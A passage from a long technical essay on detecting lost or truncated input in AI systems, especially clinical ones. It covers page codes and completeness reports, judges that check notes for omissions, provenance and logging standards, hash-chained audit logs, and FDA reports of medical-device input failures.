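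| Record count | Missing or extra records | Changed values, or one record lost and another duplicated |
| Control total | Most missing records and changed numbers | Values in the wrong place, errors that cancel out, all changes to words |
| Checksum | Almost any change | Nothing significant, but it can't compare a scan with its text |
| Page markers | Missing, repeated or reordered pages | Changes within a page |
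| End marker | A lost ending | A lost beginning or middle |

Several of these checks together take little work. Public Health England could have compared the number of cases in the laboratories' files with the number in its central system, and the difference would have exposed the fault on the first day.

### Two hundred pages and two hundred codes

Suppose the clinic has a 200-page record. After converting the scan to text, a program adds a different random code to the foot of each page, such as K7QX2M, and keeps a list of the codes. Just before the harness sends the final prompt, another program searches it for all 200 codes.

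A six-character code drawn from 32 letters and digits has 32⁶, or about 1.07 billion, possible values, so a given code is very unlikely to appear by accident. An ordinary page number is less reliable because "73" might also be the patient's weight.

At the same density as the clinic's earlier record, each page has about 667 tokens, and the code adds perhaps five. If the harness passes on at most 100,000 tokens of an attachment, the first 148 pages fit and the cut falls about 80 tokens before the end of page 149. The search finds 148 codes, and the codes for pages 149 to 200 are missing, which shows where the loss is and roughly how large it is. If the harness had removed pages from the middle, their codes would be missing, and a repeated page would produce a repeated code.

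Suppose that all 200 pages fit, but a fault removes one paragraph from the middle of page 73. The program still finds all 200 codes, because the code at the foot of page 73 shows only that the foot of the page arrived. A code after every paragraph would detect the loss, but at ten paragraphs to a page, the codes would add about 10,000 tokens, or 7.5% of the record's length, compared with 0.75% for one code per page. Comparing each page's character count before and after would also detect the loss, without adding anything to the prompt. Neither method would detect a program replacing "now allergic" with "not allergic".

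The codes test only the steps between where the program adds them and where it looks for them. Because this program adds them after the conversion, they can't reveal a handwritten note that the conversion skipped or two sheets that went through the scanner together. The clinic could cover scanning and conversion too by printing the codes on the paper before scanning it. The conversion program might then misread a code and cause a false alarm, but someone can resolve that by looking at the page.

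### Why the model's own assurance is weak evidence

Asking the model whether it read the whole record can't replace the program's check against the list of 200 codes. The model lacks that list, so if the text stops neatly after page 148, the model can't distinguish it from a complete 148-page record.

Asking the model to repeat the code from page 200 is a better test. The model couldn't guess the code, so a correct reply shows that the code reached it. The test also catches cuts made by the model's server, which can shorten a prompt after the harness sends it, as Ollama does. If the server reports how many tokens it processed, the harness can compare that number with its own count instead. A wrong reply is harder to interpret, because the model may have received the code and copied it incorrectly.

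A correct code also doesn't show that the model used the page. Saltzer and colleagues made a similar point about ARPANET, an early computer network. It confirmed every message it delivered, but this was never very helpful to applications because the confirmation didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message.

### A completeness report

The harness can put the results of its checks into a completeness report. The report should state how many items the harness expected and delivered, which ranges are missing, which conversions took place, what failed, and how to fetch the rest. For the 200-page record cut at 100,000 tokens, it might look like this:

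| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Scanned patient record |
| Expected | 200 pages |
| Delivered | 148 complete page codes, in order, and part of page 149 |
| Omitted | End of page 149 and all of pages 150 to 200, because of a 100,000-token limit |
| Conversions | Scan to text on all pages, without underlining or strikethrough |
| Failures | Page 31: no text recognised |
| Not checked | Whether individual words and numbers are correct |
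| To fetch the rest | Request pages by number, as text or as images |

Page 31 is on the list of failures although its code arrived, because the program adds a code even to an empty page. Without the row for things not checked, a report of 200 pages out of 200 could look like a guarantee that every dose is right. If the source gives no total, the "expected" field should read "unknown" and not repeat the number delivered.

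The model needs a short notice where the text stops, stating which pages are missing and how to request them. If the agent fetches more pages, the harness has to update the notice, because the old one would be wrong.

The operator needs the full report for every request, and an alert when something essential is missing. Saltzer and colleagues suggest treating two or more failures on the same file as a sign that part of the system needs repair. If a length limit cut off the input, trying again will produce the same cut, so the operator has to raise the limit or have the system process the record in parts.

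The answer should include a sentence telling the reader which pages it covers, such as "Based on pages 1 to 148 and part of page 149, out of 200; page 31 could not be read." The harness should add this sentence itself, because the model might leave it out. The sentence should be part of the answer's text so that it stays when a doctor pastes the answer into a referral letter. For a question about drug allergies, a warning may not be enough, and the harness could withhold the answer until the system has processed the remaining pages.

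### What agents do after a notice

The best available figures on how agents respond to truncation notices come from *TurnCost*, which analysed 600 published runs of coding agents with 56,164 tool results. Only 518 results (0.92%) contained a truncation notice. Of these notices, 468 included guidance, such as suggesting a more specific search, and the other 50 only marked the cut.

The agent's next action narrowed the query 76.9% of the time after a notice with guidance, and 44.0% of the time after a bare notice. No agent repeated the same command.

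The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the notices were not assigned at random. The runs came from two harnesses and two models, and the type of notice may have depended on the harness or the tool, so part of the gap could reflect differences between agents or tasks. Narrowing a query also doesn't prove that the agent recovered the missing text. The published collection excluded runs that reached their step limit, so it may omit agents that kept trying and failing to recover that text.

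*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,400 runs of two coding agents on 100 programming tasks under many deletion rules. Under some rules, the harness replaced randomly chosen tool results with a one-line note that it had deleted them. The agents fetched deleted file contents again 1.5 to 5 times as often as contents that had stayed in the history, and the difference was significant in 23 of 24 comparisons. Because these deletions were random, this is good evidence that agents notice a marked gap and go back for the content. They fetched only 16 to 50% of the deleted contents again, though they may not have needed the rest.

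The form of the deletion mattered a lot. The table covers runs in which the harness deleted half of the tool output before the agent could read it.

| What the harness did | Trae agent, tasks solved out of 100 | Mini-SWE-agent, tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted nothing | 74.6 | 72.6 |
| Replaced half of the results with a note | 73 | 72 |
| Removed half of the tokens from every result and added a note | 29 | 65 |

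When whole results disappeared, the agents solved about as many tasks as usual but needed far more steps, roughly twice as many for Trae agent. When fragments remained, Trae agent sometimes mistook them for damage to the project's files and tried to repair the files. It got stuck repeating the same command in 67 of 100 runs, compared with 8 when whole results disappeared. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that an explicit notice misleads an agent less than leftover fragments do.

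Another likely reason is that an agent that repeated a request for a deleted result had an even chance of getting it whole the second time, whereas every repeat under the other rule came back with half its tokens missing. Both rules included a note, so the experiment doesn't measure what the note contributes. A randomised comparison of bare and guided notices would be simple to run and would settle the question that *TurnCost* leaves open.

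Guidance may also need to explain what the missing material is. Zhang and colleagues' agents often ignored a saved report until their instructions identified it as the authoritative file.

### Finding omissions in a shorter text

Counts and codes are little help when a program is supposed to shorten the text. A good summary drops most of its source, so a missing page code doesn't indicate an error. The operator needs to know whether any important fact was left out.

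AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a short clinical note, raise this problem every day. The usual automatic check is a judge, a second model that compares the note with the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports the benchmark results mentioned earlier, in which models detected added or altered content in clinical notes much better than missing content. The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and they designed one of the methods they recommend. They have published the prompts, the test notes and the judges' verdicts.

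Each test pairs a correct note with a copy containing one error. The main set has 293 pairs with an omission and 202 with added or altered content. The researchers first hoped to use notes written by clinicians as the correct versions, but all 98 they examined differed from their own transcripts in at least one material way. They therefore had models list the facts in each transcript, checked the lists and repaired the notes to match. Removing a fact completely was also difficult, because about a third of the facts in the notes appeared more than once.

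The first measure is a paired score:

paired score = (pairs where the flawed note gets the lower mark + half of the ties) / all pairs.

The scores given earlier came from eight versions of an ordinary judge. Guessing would score 0.5, so these judges did little better than guessing on omissions. In practice, a judge has no correct copy to compare with and must decide whether to flag a single note. The best of the eight flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the judge to look for omissions, asking it eight times or having software rewrite its prompt did not make it usable. Marking each gap helped models in AbsenceBench, but it isn't possible here because nobody knows where the gaps are.

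What did help was replacing the question "is anything missing?" with many questions about particular facts. Fox and colleagues' pipeline works in four steps.

1. A model lists the medically relevant facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without access to the note.
2. A second check removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
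4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

On 131 of the omission pairs, held out for a final test, an ordinary judge scored 0.570. It scored 0.634 when given the list of facts but still asked for one overall mark, and a simpler version of the pipeline with a verdict on each fact scored 0.786. The list alone therefore accounts for 0.064 of the 0.216 improvement, or about 30%.

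Averaging the verdicts in the last step of the pipeline hides a serious omission, since one missing fact out of 38 lowers the average by less than three percentage points. With the same verdicts and the same 2.1% false alarm rate, flagging a note when any critical fact was marked absent detected 20.6% of the flawed notes, while a threshold on the average detected 7.6%.

A second method uses a single request, which instructs the judge to list the facts first and then check each one. The optimising software wrote this prompt while the researchers were trying to improve the judge. The method worked only when the judge was allowed to reason at length. The table compares both methods with the best ordinary judge, and its last three columns apply the rates to 1,000 notes, 100 of which have an omission.

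| Method | Flawed notes flagged | Correct notes flagged | Omissions found | False alarms | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 8 | 59 | 92 |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 25 | 24 | 75 |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | 37 | 56 | 63 |

The single prompt finds more omissions and costs about $0.05 per note, compared with $0.45 for the pipeline. But it returns only a score, so someone has to reread the whole note against the transcript. The pipeline outputs the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, which a doctor can check in seconds. Both false alarm rates come from only 112 correct notes, and the researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results.

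Neither method is good enough to certify that a note is complete. Even among omissions graded critical, the pipeline found only 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. When the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the pipeline found none of the 57 omissions and the single prompt found four. These omissions may matter less because someone who reads the whole note can still find the fact, but a doctor who reads only the examination section will miss it.

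The pipeline might also have an unfair advantage, because it works in much the same way as the researchers built the test. They answer that another fact-by-fact method, which used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, scored about as well on paired omissions. One of the researchers, a doctor, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. However, no outside clinician has checked the omission labels.

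The rates changed sharply on 261 notes from a census of deployed scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of notes in which reviewers had found no problem. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of the same two groups. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the reviewers missed, since real notes leave out more than the test notes do. After the researchers reset its threshold for the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. A hospital would therefore have to measure detection and false-alarm rates on its own notes before relying on either method.

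The same procedure could check a compaction summary before the agent continues from it. A program would list the user's facts and rules from the history, look for each one in the summary and add any that were missing. False alarms would do less harm than in a clinic, because an unnecessary addition would only make the summary a little longer. Fox and colleagues tested only clinical notes, so nobody knows whether the detection rates would be similar for compaction summaries.

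## Provenance records, logs and audits

A completeness report covers one request at the time the system handles it. If a doctor questions an AI summary six weeks later, someone has to work out what the model received and where it came from. This requires a provenance record, which shows the source of each piece of data and what people or programs did to it.

### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a general vocabulary for provenance records with three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

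Named relations connect entities, activities and agents. The record of an OCR conversion contains four of them: the conversion "used" the scan and "was associated with" the OCR program, and the text "was generated by" the conversion and "was derived from" the scan. An object that changes can count as several entities. In W3C's example, a car in Boston is one entity and the same car in Cambridge is another. The scan and its text are likewise separate entities, each with its own history.

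Suppose page 3 of a scanned laboratory report gives a patient's potassium as 6.1 mmol/L, which is high enough to need prompt attention, and an AI summary includes the sentence "Potassium was high at 6.1 mmol/L." The table shows the chain from the scan to that sentence. Each activity used the entity in the row above. I invented the versions and hashes, and real hashes are much longer.

| Entity | Activity that generated it | Agent | Hash |
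|---|---|---|---|
| Image of page 3 | Scanning | Clerk, using scanner software 4.2 | 7c1e |
| Text of page 3 | Character recognition | OCR program 5.1 | b920 |
| Entry "potassium, 6.1, mmol/L" | Extraction of values | Extraction program 1.7 | 41d8 |
| Final prompt | Prompt assembly | Harness 2.8 | 03fa |
| Summary with the potassium sentence | Writing | Model, with its exact version | e65d |

A chain like this can still hide a loss if its entities are too large. W3C points out that an activity can use something that has no effect on the result. If an artist mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas, the painting doesn't derive from that paint. In the clinic's case, the harness read all 60 pages of the patient's record and cut the last 12. An entry listing the prompt as derived from the record would be true, but an investigator couldn't tell from it that page 52 was missing. With one entity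 per page, the prompt would not be listed as derived from page 52. W3C leaves the level of detail to each application.

PROV also has a type of entity called a plan, which lists the steps someone intended. If the plan requires the harness to deliver 60 pages and the record shows 48, a program can detect the mismatch without understanding the text.

The chain for a laboratory value begins before the scan. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (Li and Plebani, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of traceability. Metrological traceability links a measurement to a reference standard through an unbroken series of calibrations. Algorithmic traceability means that someone can reconstruct how software got from its source data to its output. A record can provide one without the other. The clinic might be able to trace the 6.1 through every program and still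 not know which instrument produced it, or whether blood cells had burst in the tube, releasing potassium and making the result falsely high.

Li and Plebani propose a dossier for each AI system used with laboratory data. It would record the substance measured, the unit, the measurement procedure, the instrument platform, the calibration status, the normal range and any known uncertainty, as well as how software converted units and handled missing values. A number that arrives without its unit or method has lost information, even if every digit is correct. Their article is a viewpoint and doesn't test whether such dossiers prevent errors.

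### What a matching hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. If an auditor hashes the stored text of page 3 and gets b920 again, the text is byte-for-byte identical to the text the system hashed at the time.

A matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed since the system hashed it. If the OCR program had already misread 6.1 as 4.1, the hash of the wrong text would still match at every later check. A match also doesn't show that the file was complete when the system hashed it, or that the model used it. To check the conversion, someone has to compare the text with the image. A second OCR program can help, but both programs may misread the same smudged digit in the same way.

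A mismatch isn't proof of harm either, since scanning the same sheet twice will almost certainly produce two different hashes.

### Links from each claim to a page

A reader of the summary usually wants to check one sentence rather than the whole chain, so the system can attach a link to each claim that gives the document, its hash, the page and, if possible, the exact passage. The link should open the image of the page. If it opened only the converted text, a doctor checking a misread value would see the same error and take it as confirmation.

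Links between claims and their cited pages are often wrong. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can check and repair them. The system splits an answer into claims and checks each one against only the text and image of its cited page. If a claim fails, the system searches up to two pages before and after the cited page for a better citation. It then keeps the claim, changes the page number or removes the claim.

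The main test had 928 claims, 318 of them with correct citations. The researchers planted an error in each of the other 610: 362 true claims cited the wrong page, 113 had only partial support, 82 were fabricated and 53 had a changed value. A checker that rejected every claim would score 65.7%. AtomCite judged 93.7% of the claims correctly with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 93.0% with both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

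The page images helped the system most in accepting correct citations. With only text from the better of two OCR programs, it accepted at most 73 to 79% of these citations, depending on the model, compared with 90 to 91% when it also had the images. The documents included many scans and some handwriting, so the gap would probably be smaller for files that began as digital text.

Repairs raised the share of claims with a correct citation from 34.3% to between 87.0% and 89.9%. The starting share was low because the researchers planted many errors, so ordinary answers would improve by less. The repairs also kept about 92% of the claims that had been right from the start. But for 30.7% of the claims that cited the wrong page, the right page was more than two pages away. The system removes such claims, which here would omit about 111 true statements from the output. Qian and colleagues acknowledge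 that wrong removals delete truthful content, and recommend that a person review removals when the stakes are high.

Even perfect citations don't reveal evidence that an answer leaves out. Suppose page 4 of the laboratory report contains a repeat test, with a potassium of 4.3 and a note that the first sample was damaged. The sentence "Potassium was high at 6.1 mmol/L (page 3)" still has a correct citation, and AtomCite would rightly accept it. A doctor who clicked the link would see 6.1 on the page and might treat a problem the patient doesn't have. Finding the omission requires checking whether each important fact in the source reached the summary, as the fact-by-fact method for clinical notes does. A list of pages that no claim cites would be easy to produce and would help with that search, although many uncited pages will be irrelevant.

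### What a log needs

To reconstruct an answer, an investigator needs at least the following.

| Item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Source identifiers, with versions and hashes | Finding the same original, even if someone has since replaced it |
| Raw tool results, before any cut | Comparing what a tool returned with what the model received |
| Every transformation, with its input and output | Finding the step where content disappeared |
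| The exact final prompt, including resized images | Establishing the delivered input |
| Model and software versions | Rerunning the same system |
| Settings, such as length limits | Explaining a cut |
| Warnings and errors | Establishing who could have known |
| The complete output | Comparing the answer with both the prompt and the source |

People often log only the prompt and the answer. If truncation makes two patients' records identical, the logged prompts are also identical, so someone reading the log can't tell the records apart any more than the model could.

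TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a checklist for heads of information security, covers more than most logs record but would leave part of this gap open. It includes versions, timestamps, outputs, tool calls and errors. Under "input", it lists the data the user submitted, not the prompt the harness assembled. A company that followed the list literally could have the doctor's uploaded file and the model's answer but no copy of the 48 pages in between.

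The log should also include the token count that the model server reports, because the server can truncate the prompt again after the harness sends it.

### What tracing tools record by default

Many companies base their logs on OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does while it handles a request. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists token counts as "Recommended" but the messages sent to the model as "Opt-In". A developer who accepts the defaults will therefore record the size of each prompt but not its content.

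A developer who turns on content capture may still get only part of the content. OpenTelemetry lets developers limit the length of recorded values, and the rule quoted in *Fix sdk/log record attr value limit* (MrAlias, 2024) requires software to truncate any text above the limit. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* sets no limit by default, so this truncation happens only if someone sets one. MrAlias's fix corrected code that counted bytes instead of characters. Most Chinese or Japanese characters take up three bytes, so with the same limit that code would have kept only about a third as many Japanese characters as English ones.

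The service that stores the traces may cut them again. In a 2024 copy of its documentation, New Relic, a monitoring company, limited each text value to 4,095 characters. The clinic's 32,000-token prompt has roughly 128,000 characters, so if the software recorded it as one text value, about 3% would remain. New Relic records an error whenever it shortens a value. Without that warning, an investigator might conclude that the model had received only a fragment of the prompt, when only the logged copy had been cut.

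These conventions may still change. OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, and TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, describes that repository as still in development. An operator can check what its own tools keep by sending a very long test prompt with a different code on each page, then searching the stored trace for the codes.

### The ISO/IEC logging standard

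An international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, is close to completion. Voting on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. On 5 June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard had just reached its final draft stage. An undated StandICT.eu listing, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, also calls it a final draft, though it may have been published since. A related European draft is at an earlier stage and went out for comment on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. Both are meant to help companies meet their logging duties under the EU's AI Act.

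*EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the 2025 draft clause by clause. Under the draft, systems must log events during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The information to log includes error codes, their severity, failed operations, retries, timestamps and the components involved. The draft includes a sample data structure but doesn't require a fixed format.

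Most of that summary concerns errors, and a silent loss produces no error. A harness that cuts a record at 32,000 tokens is working as designed, so a system could log every failure and still have no entry for the cut. The draft requires logs to support traceability and suggests linking entries to data flows, which could include prompts and transformations. The full text may be more specific than VDE's summary, but based on the summary alone, a hospital shouldn't assume that a supplier who follows the standard keeps the exact prompt.

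### Replaying stored inputs

With a sufficiently detailed log, an auditor can rerun an old request.

1. Retrieve the source and check its hash.
2. Repeat each transformation with the recorded software and settings, and compare the hash of the result with the one in the log.
3. Send the stored prompt to the same model version several times.
4. Add back anything that was missing from the prompt, and repeat step 3.

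If a hash in step 2 doesn't match, the software behaved differently the first time, perhaps because of an intermittent fault or an unrecorded update. Matching hashes show that the log is accurate and the process repeatable, but they don't show that no text was lost. A harness that always keeps the first 32,000 tokens will make the same cut again, so every hash will match although 12 pages are missing. To find the cut, the auditor has to compare each step's input with its output, for example by counting pages.

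Steps 3 and 4 show whether the loss mattered. If the model reports no allergy in all ten runs with the cut prompt, and reports the penicillin reaction in all ten with the full one, the missing page almost certainly changed the answer. For tools that query live data, the auditor should use the stored results, since the database may have changed. A replay is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model, and it covers only the requests that someone chooses to examine.

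### Planting known losses

A planted-loss audit measures how well the safeguards work. The auditor copies complete test documents and makes one known change to each copy, such as removing a page, altering a digit or deleting an instruction. The changed copies go through the normal system along with untouched ones, and the staff who handle warnings don't know which are which. The auditor then counts how many planted changes the staff or software detected, and how many untouched documents set off a false alarm. In a clinic, the documents should belong to invented patients, so that nobody acts on a damaged record.

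If the safeguards detect 45 of 50 planted losses, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79 to 96%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of loss the auditor planted and the processing steps those losses passed through. For instance, removing a page from the converted text doesn't test the OCR program.

The audit also can't show how often losses happen in practice. If it detects 90% of planted losses and finds 18 real ones, those figures imply 20 real losses in total only if real losses are as easy to detect as planted ones. They may well be harder to detect, because the auditor tends to plant losses that somebody has already thought of.

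Qian and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to tell whether a citation is wrong. Besides their planted errors, they collected 2,468 apparent errors that models had made on their own, which an automatic rule had labelled as errors because the cited page wasn't among the known pages of evidence. At first, the checkers seemed to do much worse on these natural errors, getting 70 to 90% right compared with 92 to 97% on planted ones. Two people then examined every case where a checker had disagreed with the label. They agreed that 450 of the "errors" were correct citations, so much of the gap came from bad labels. The bad labels had also reversed a ranking, making the version without images seem better than the one with images because it rejected almost everything, including 44 to 49% of the correct citations in this set.

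Planted errors need checking too. Qian and colleagues constructed 682 and discarded 72, about one in ten, mostly because the document contained the same evidence somewhere else. If they had kept those cases, a checker that correctly accepted the claims would have been marked wrong. An auditor who removes one mention of a penicillin allergy should likewise check that the record doesn't mention it elsewhere.

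### Sampling outputs against their sources

Of the three audits, only a random sample of real answers from a defined period can estimate how often losses reach users. For each answer, a reviewer reads the original source and lists the facts that matter to the question before looking at the answer, since a fluent answer could influence what the reviewer looks for. The reviewer then checks whether the answer includes each fact. If one is missing, the log shows whether the model received it.

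The sample has to be large when losses are rare. If a loss affects a share p of answers, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an auditor reviews n answers and finds no loss, the 95% upper confidence limit on the loss rate p is about 3/n. An auditor who finds no loss in 300 answers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. In a system that produces 10,000 answers a day, that allows up to about 100 bad answers daily. Reviewing more answers to high-risk questions, such as those about allergies, makes better use of reviewers' time, provided the auditor corrects for the oversampling by weighting the results when estimating the overall rate.

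Reviewers make mistakes as well. Qian and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 89% of the claims in one set of disputed cases and 84% in another, and the researchers excluded 109 claims because the annotators' judgements conflicted. The researchers also checked 50 of the 1,554 undisputed cases and found no wrong labels. They calculated that this is compatible with an error rate of up to 7.3%, or about 113 of the 1,554.

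### Logs that reveal later changes

After a serious error, the people who run a system may have a reason to alter its log. A plain checksum can reveal accidental damage, such as corruption from a faulty disk, but not tampering by someone who can edit both the record and its checksum. That person could change "48 pages delivered" to "60 pages delivered" and replace the checksum with a new one. A cryptographic hash stored beside the record has the same weakness, since anyone can calculate it.

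An append-only log lets people add entries but not edit or delete them. TechTarget recommends this for compliance records. The restriction is only as strong as the controls on the administrator who could switch it off, so a log can also link its entries by hash:

h₁ = H(record 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, record 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, record 3)

and so on, where H is the hash function. Each hash depends on all the earlier records. If someone changes record 2, then h₂ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash.

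An administrator could still change record 2 and recompute every hash from there on. To make such changes detectable, the operator regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. If the auditor received h₁₀₀₀ at midnight, nobody can later change any of the first 1,000 records without producing a different h₁₀₀₀. The auditor's copy also exposes truncation of the log. If someone deletes the last 50 of those 1,000 records, the remaining links still match, but the chain ends at h₉₅₀ while the auditor holds h₁₀₀₀.

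Linked records can still be false. If the harness wrote "60 pages delivered" when it had delivered 48, the chain preserves that error. The chain also can't reveal that an event went unlogged unless another source, such as a numbered list of requests kept by a separate system, shows that an entry should exist. Changes made between midnight and the next transfer may also go unnoticed, so operators of critical systems should send hashes more often.

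### Privacy, storage and retention

The main objection to detailed logs is privacy. In a medical system, a log of every prompt is a second copy of patients' records, often kept in a software engineering system with weaker protection than the medical archive. This is a good reason for tracing tools to leave content out by default. An operator can reduce the risk by restricting access to the logs and by logging only a reference and a hash when the archive already keeps the original. But a hash can only verify a copy that still exists. If the archive deletes a scan, nobody can recover it from the hash or replay the input.

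Deletion also conflicts with an append-only log, because a patient may have a right to have data erased, but removing a record breaks the chain. Operators usually keep the content outside the chain and store only hashes in it, so they can delete the content and leave the chain intact. A hash can still reveal a short value. For example, a potassium result from 1.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1 has only 91 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each value before hashing it prevents this, as long as the operator deletes the random number with the content.

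Logging full prompts takes less storage than people might expect when requests are simple. At about four characters per token, a 32,000-token prompt takes up 128 kilobytes, so 10,000 a day add up to 1.3 gigabytes, or under half a terabyte a year. Agents need far more storage because the harness resends the growing history at every step. With 10,000 tasks a day, each with 50 steps and prompts averaging 32,000 tokens, the log would grow by 64 gigabytes a day. Most of that is repeated text, so the operator can store each message once and log each prompt as an ordered list of hashes. If each task's history grows steadily to 64,000 tokens, this reduces the total to about 2.6 gigabytes a day.

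How long to keep the log is harder to decide. VDE's summary of the draft standard states that operators needn't keep logs indefinitely and should store long term only those required for legal or regulatory purposes. But some faults take weeks to find. Claude Code's deletion bug lasted 15 days, and users complained for most of August 2025 before Anthropic began investigating its misrouted requests. An operator that kept prompts for only a week would have lost the earliest evidence in both cases.

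A reasonable compromise is to keep hashes, page counts, versions and warnings for years, and full prompts for a few months. The operator could also keep a small random sample of full records for longer, under tighter access. The sample would let the operator estimate how often input was lost, but if an answer had harmed a patient a year earlier, the prompt behind it would probably have been deleted.

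## Input failures observed in medical AI

Audits like these look for lost input, but much of the evidence on failures in medical AI comes from problems that somebody happened to notice and report. In the United States, such reports go to MAUDE, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. Device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Importers and hospitals must also report certain events, and anyone else can report voluntarily.

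A 2023 analysis examined 266 events from this database that were reported between 2015 and October 2021 and involved 25 machine-learning devices. Problems with data input were the main contributor in 82% of the events. The analysis defined input very broadly, so this figure does not establish that lost input is the greatest danger in medical AI.

### What counted as an input problem

The researchers assigned each event to one main cause. The published categories add up to 265, so one event is unaccounted for.

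| Where the problem arose | Events | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The device captured no data | 203 | Broken parts, overheating, scans that stopped partway |
| The device captured faulty data | 15 | Images with parts cut off, known lesions barely visible |
| The user set up the device wrongly | 11 | Wrong calibration, badly positioned patient |
| The device processed the data wrongly | 28 | Inaccurate heart rates, insulin doses that were too high |
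| The device was unsuitable for the purpose | 7 | Relying on a heart-rhythm monitor to rule out a heart attack |
| The device failed to display results | 1 | A screen that froze |

The first two rows make up the 82%. In most of these events a machine produced no data, which its operator could hardly overlook. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 events. Without it, input problems account for 34 of the remaining 82 events, or about 41%. In only 15 events (5.6%) did damaged data reach the device. This is closer to silent loss, but staff evidently noticed those events too.

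Problems of use were more likely to harm a patient than problems with the device. Of the 18 use problems (the 11 set-up errors and the 7 unsuitable uses), 10 harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 events caused by the device. The relative risk was 4.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 7. This ratio may partly reflect reporting habits, since users have less reason to report their own harmless mistakes. Most of the 18 were also input problems in the ordinary sense, because a wrong setting changes what the device receives as input.

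### Cases of altered or missing input

Several reports to the FDA describe input that was wrong or incomplete while the device carried on working:

- Someone defined a calibration curve in radiotherapy planning software as absolute density, which was the wrong quantity. Seven patients received higher doses of radiation than intended. This is the closest case to a unit error.
- In another radiotherapy case, a manual override made the software model the patient's body as water. The patient received a 10% overdose.
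- A user replaced the manufacturer's settings on a heart ultrasound machine with their own. The signs of a leaking valve did not show up, and treatment was delayed. The patient died, though nobody knows how much the delay contributed.
- Incorrectly entered data led a doctor to place biopsy markers in the wrong part of a patient's breast, and the patient needed surgery to remove them.

Information can also be lost after a device has processed it correctly. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two reports of a remote heart-rate monitoring platform failing to send emergency alerts to the staff who should have received them. Neither failure seriously harmed a patient, but when no alert arrives, a nurse can't tell from that alone whether the patient is stable or the alert wasn't delivered.

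Readers can make a similar mistake when a result covers less than they think. A consumer heart monitor gave five people a reading of "normal sinus rhythm" while they were having heart attacks. The device detects irregular rhythms, not heart attacks, so all five readings may have been correct. One person delayed seeking emergency care because of the reading. The product's labelling stated the limitation, but a line next to the result, such as "this test cannot rule out a heart attack", would have been harder to miss.

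The examples in the 2023 analysis include no missing series of images that went unnoticed and no blank laboratory value that software treated as normal. Their absence is weak evidence that such faults are rare, because the database contains only events that somebody detected.

### Why the reports can't give a failure rate

The number of reports about a device depends on four things:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of noticed failures reported.

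Suppose hospitals use two devices 100,000 times each, and each device fails once in 1,000 uses, or 100 times in total. The first stops with an error when it fails, so staff notice 90 of its failures. The second silently loses part of its input, so they notice only two. If staff report half the failures they notice, the first device gets 45 reports and the second gets one. Anyone comparing the devices by report counts would choose the second, even though it fails just as often and staff miss 98 of its failures.

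MAUDE doesn't record how often hospitals use a device, and nobody knows the last two terms. Mandatory reporting doesn't solve this, because a manufacturer can't report a failure that nobody has noticed. In the 2023 analysis, manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports, and only 14 were voluntary.

Babic and colleagues found further problems in 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them (63%). This doesn't show that either product is unsafe, since their manufacturers may simply report more diligently. (The article also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports. This is hard to square with its own table, in which the four largest product types make up 82%.)

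Many reports also lack details an investigator would need. All the reports omitted the location of the event, 32% omitted the date, and 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional. The labels can be misleading too. Two reports were classified as deaths, but according to both, the death wasn't linked to the device. In another case, a heart scan analysis gave a false negative, and the patient later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company traced the error to one of its analysts, not its software.

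The database accepts reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths in individual cases, so it's poorly suited to detecting faults that only show up across many patients. If a harness cut the last pages from 5% of records, each answer might look reasonable on its own, and no single case would prompt a report.

### What the recall study adds

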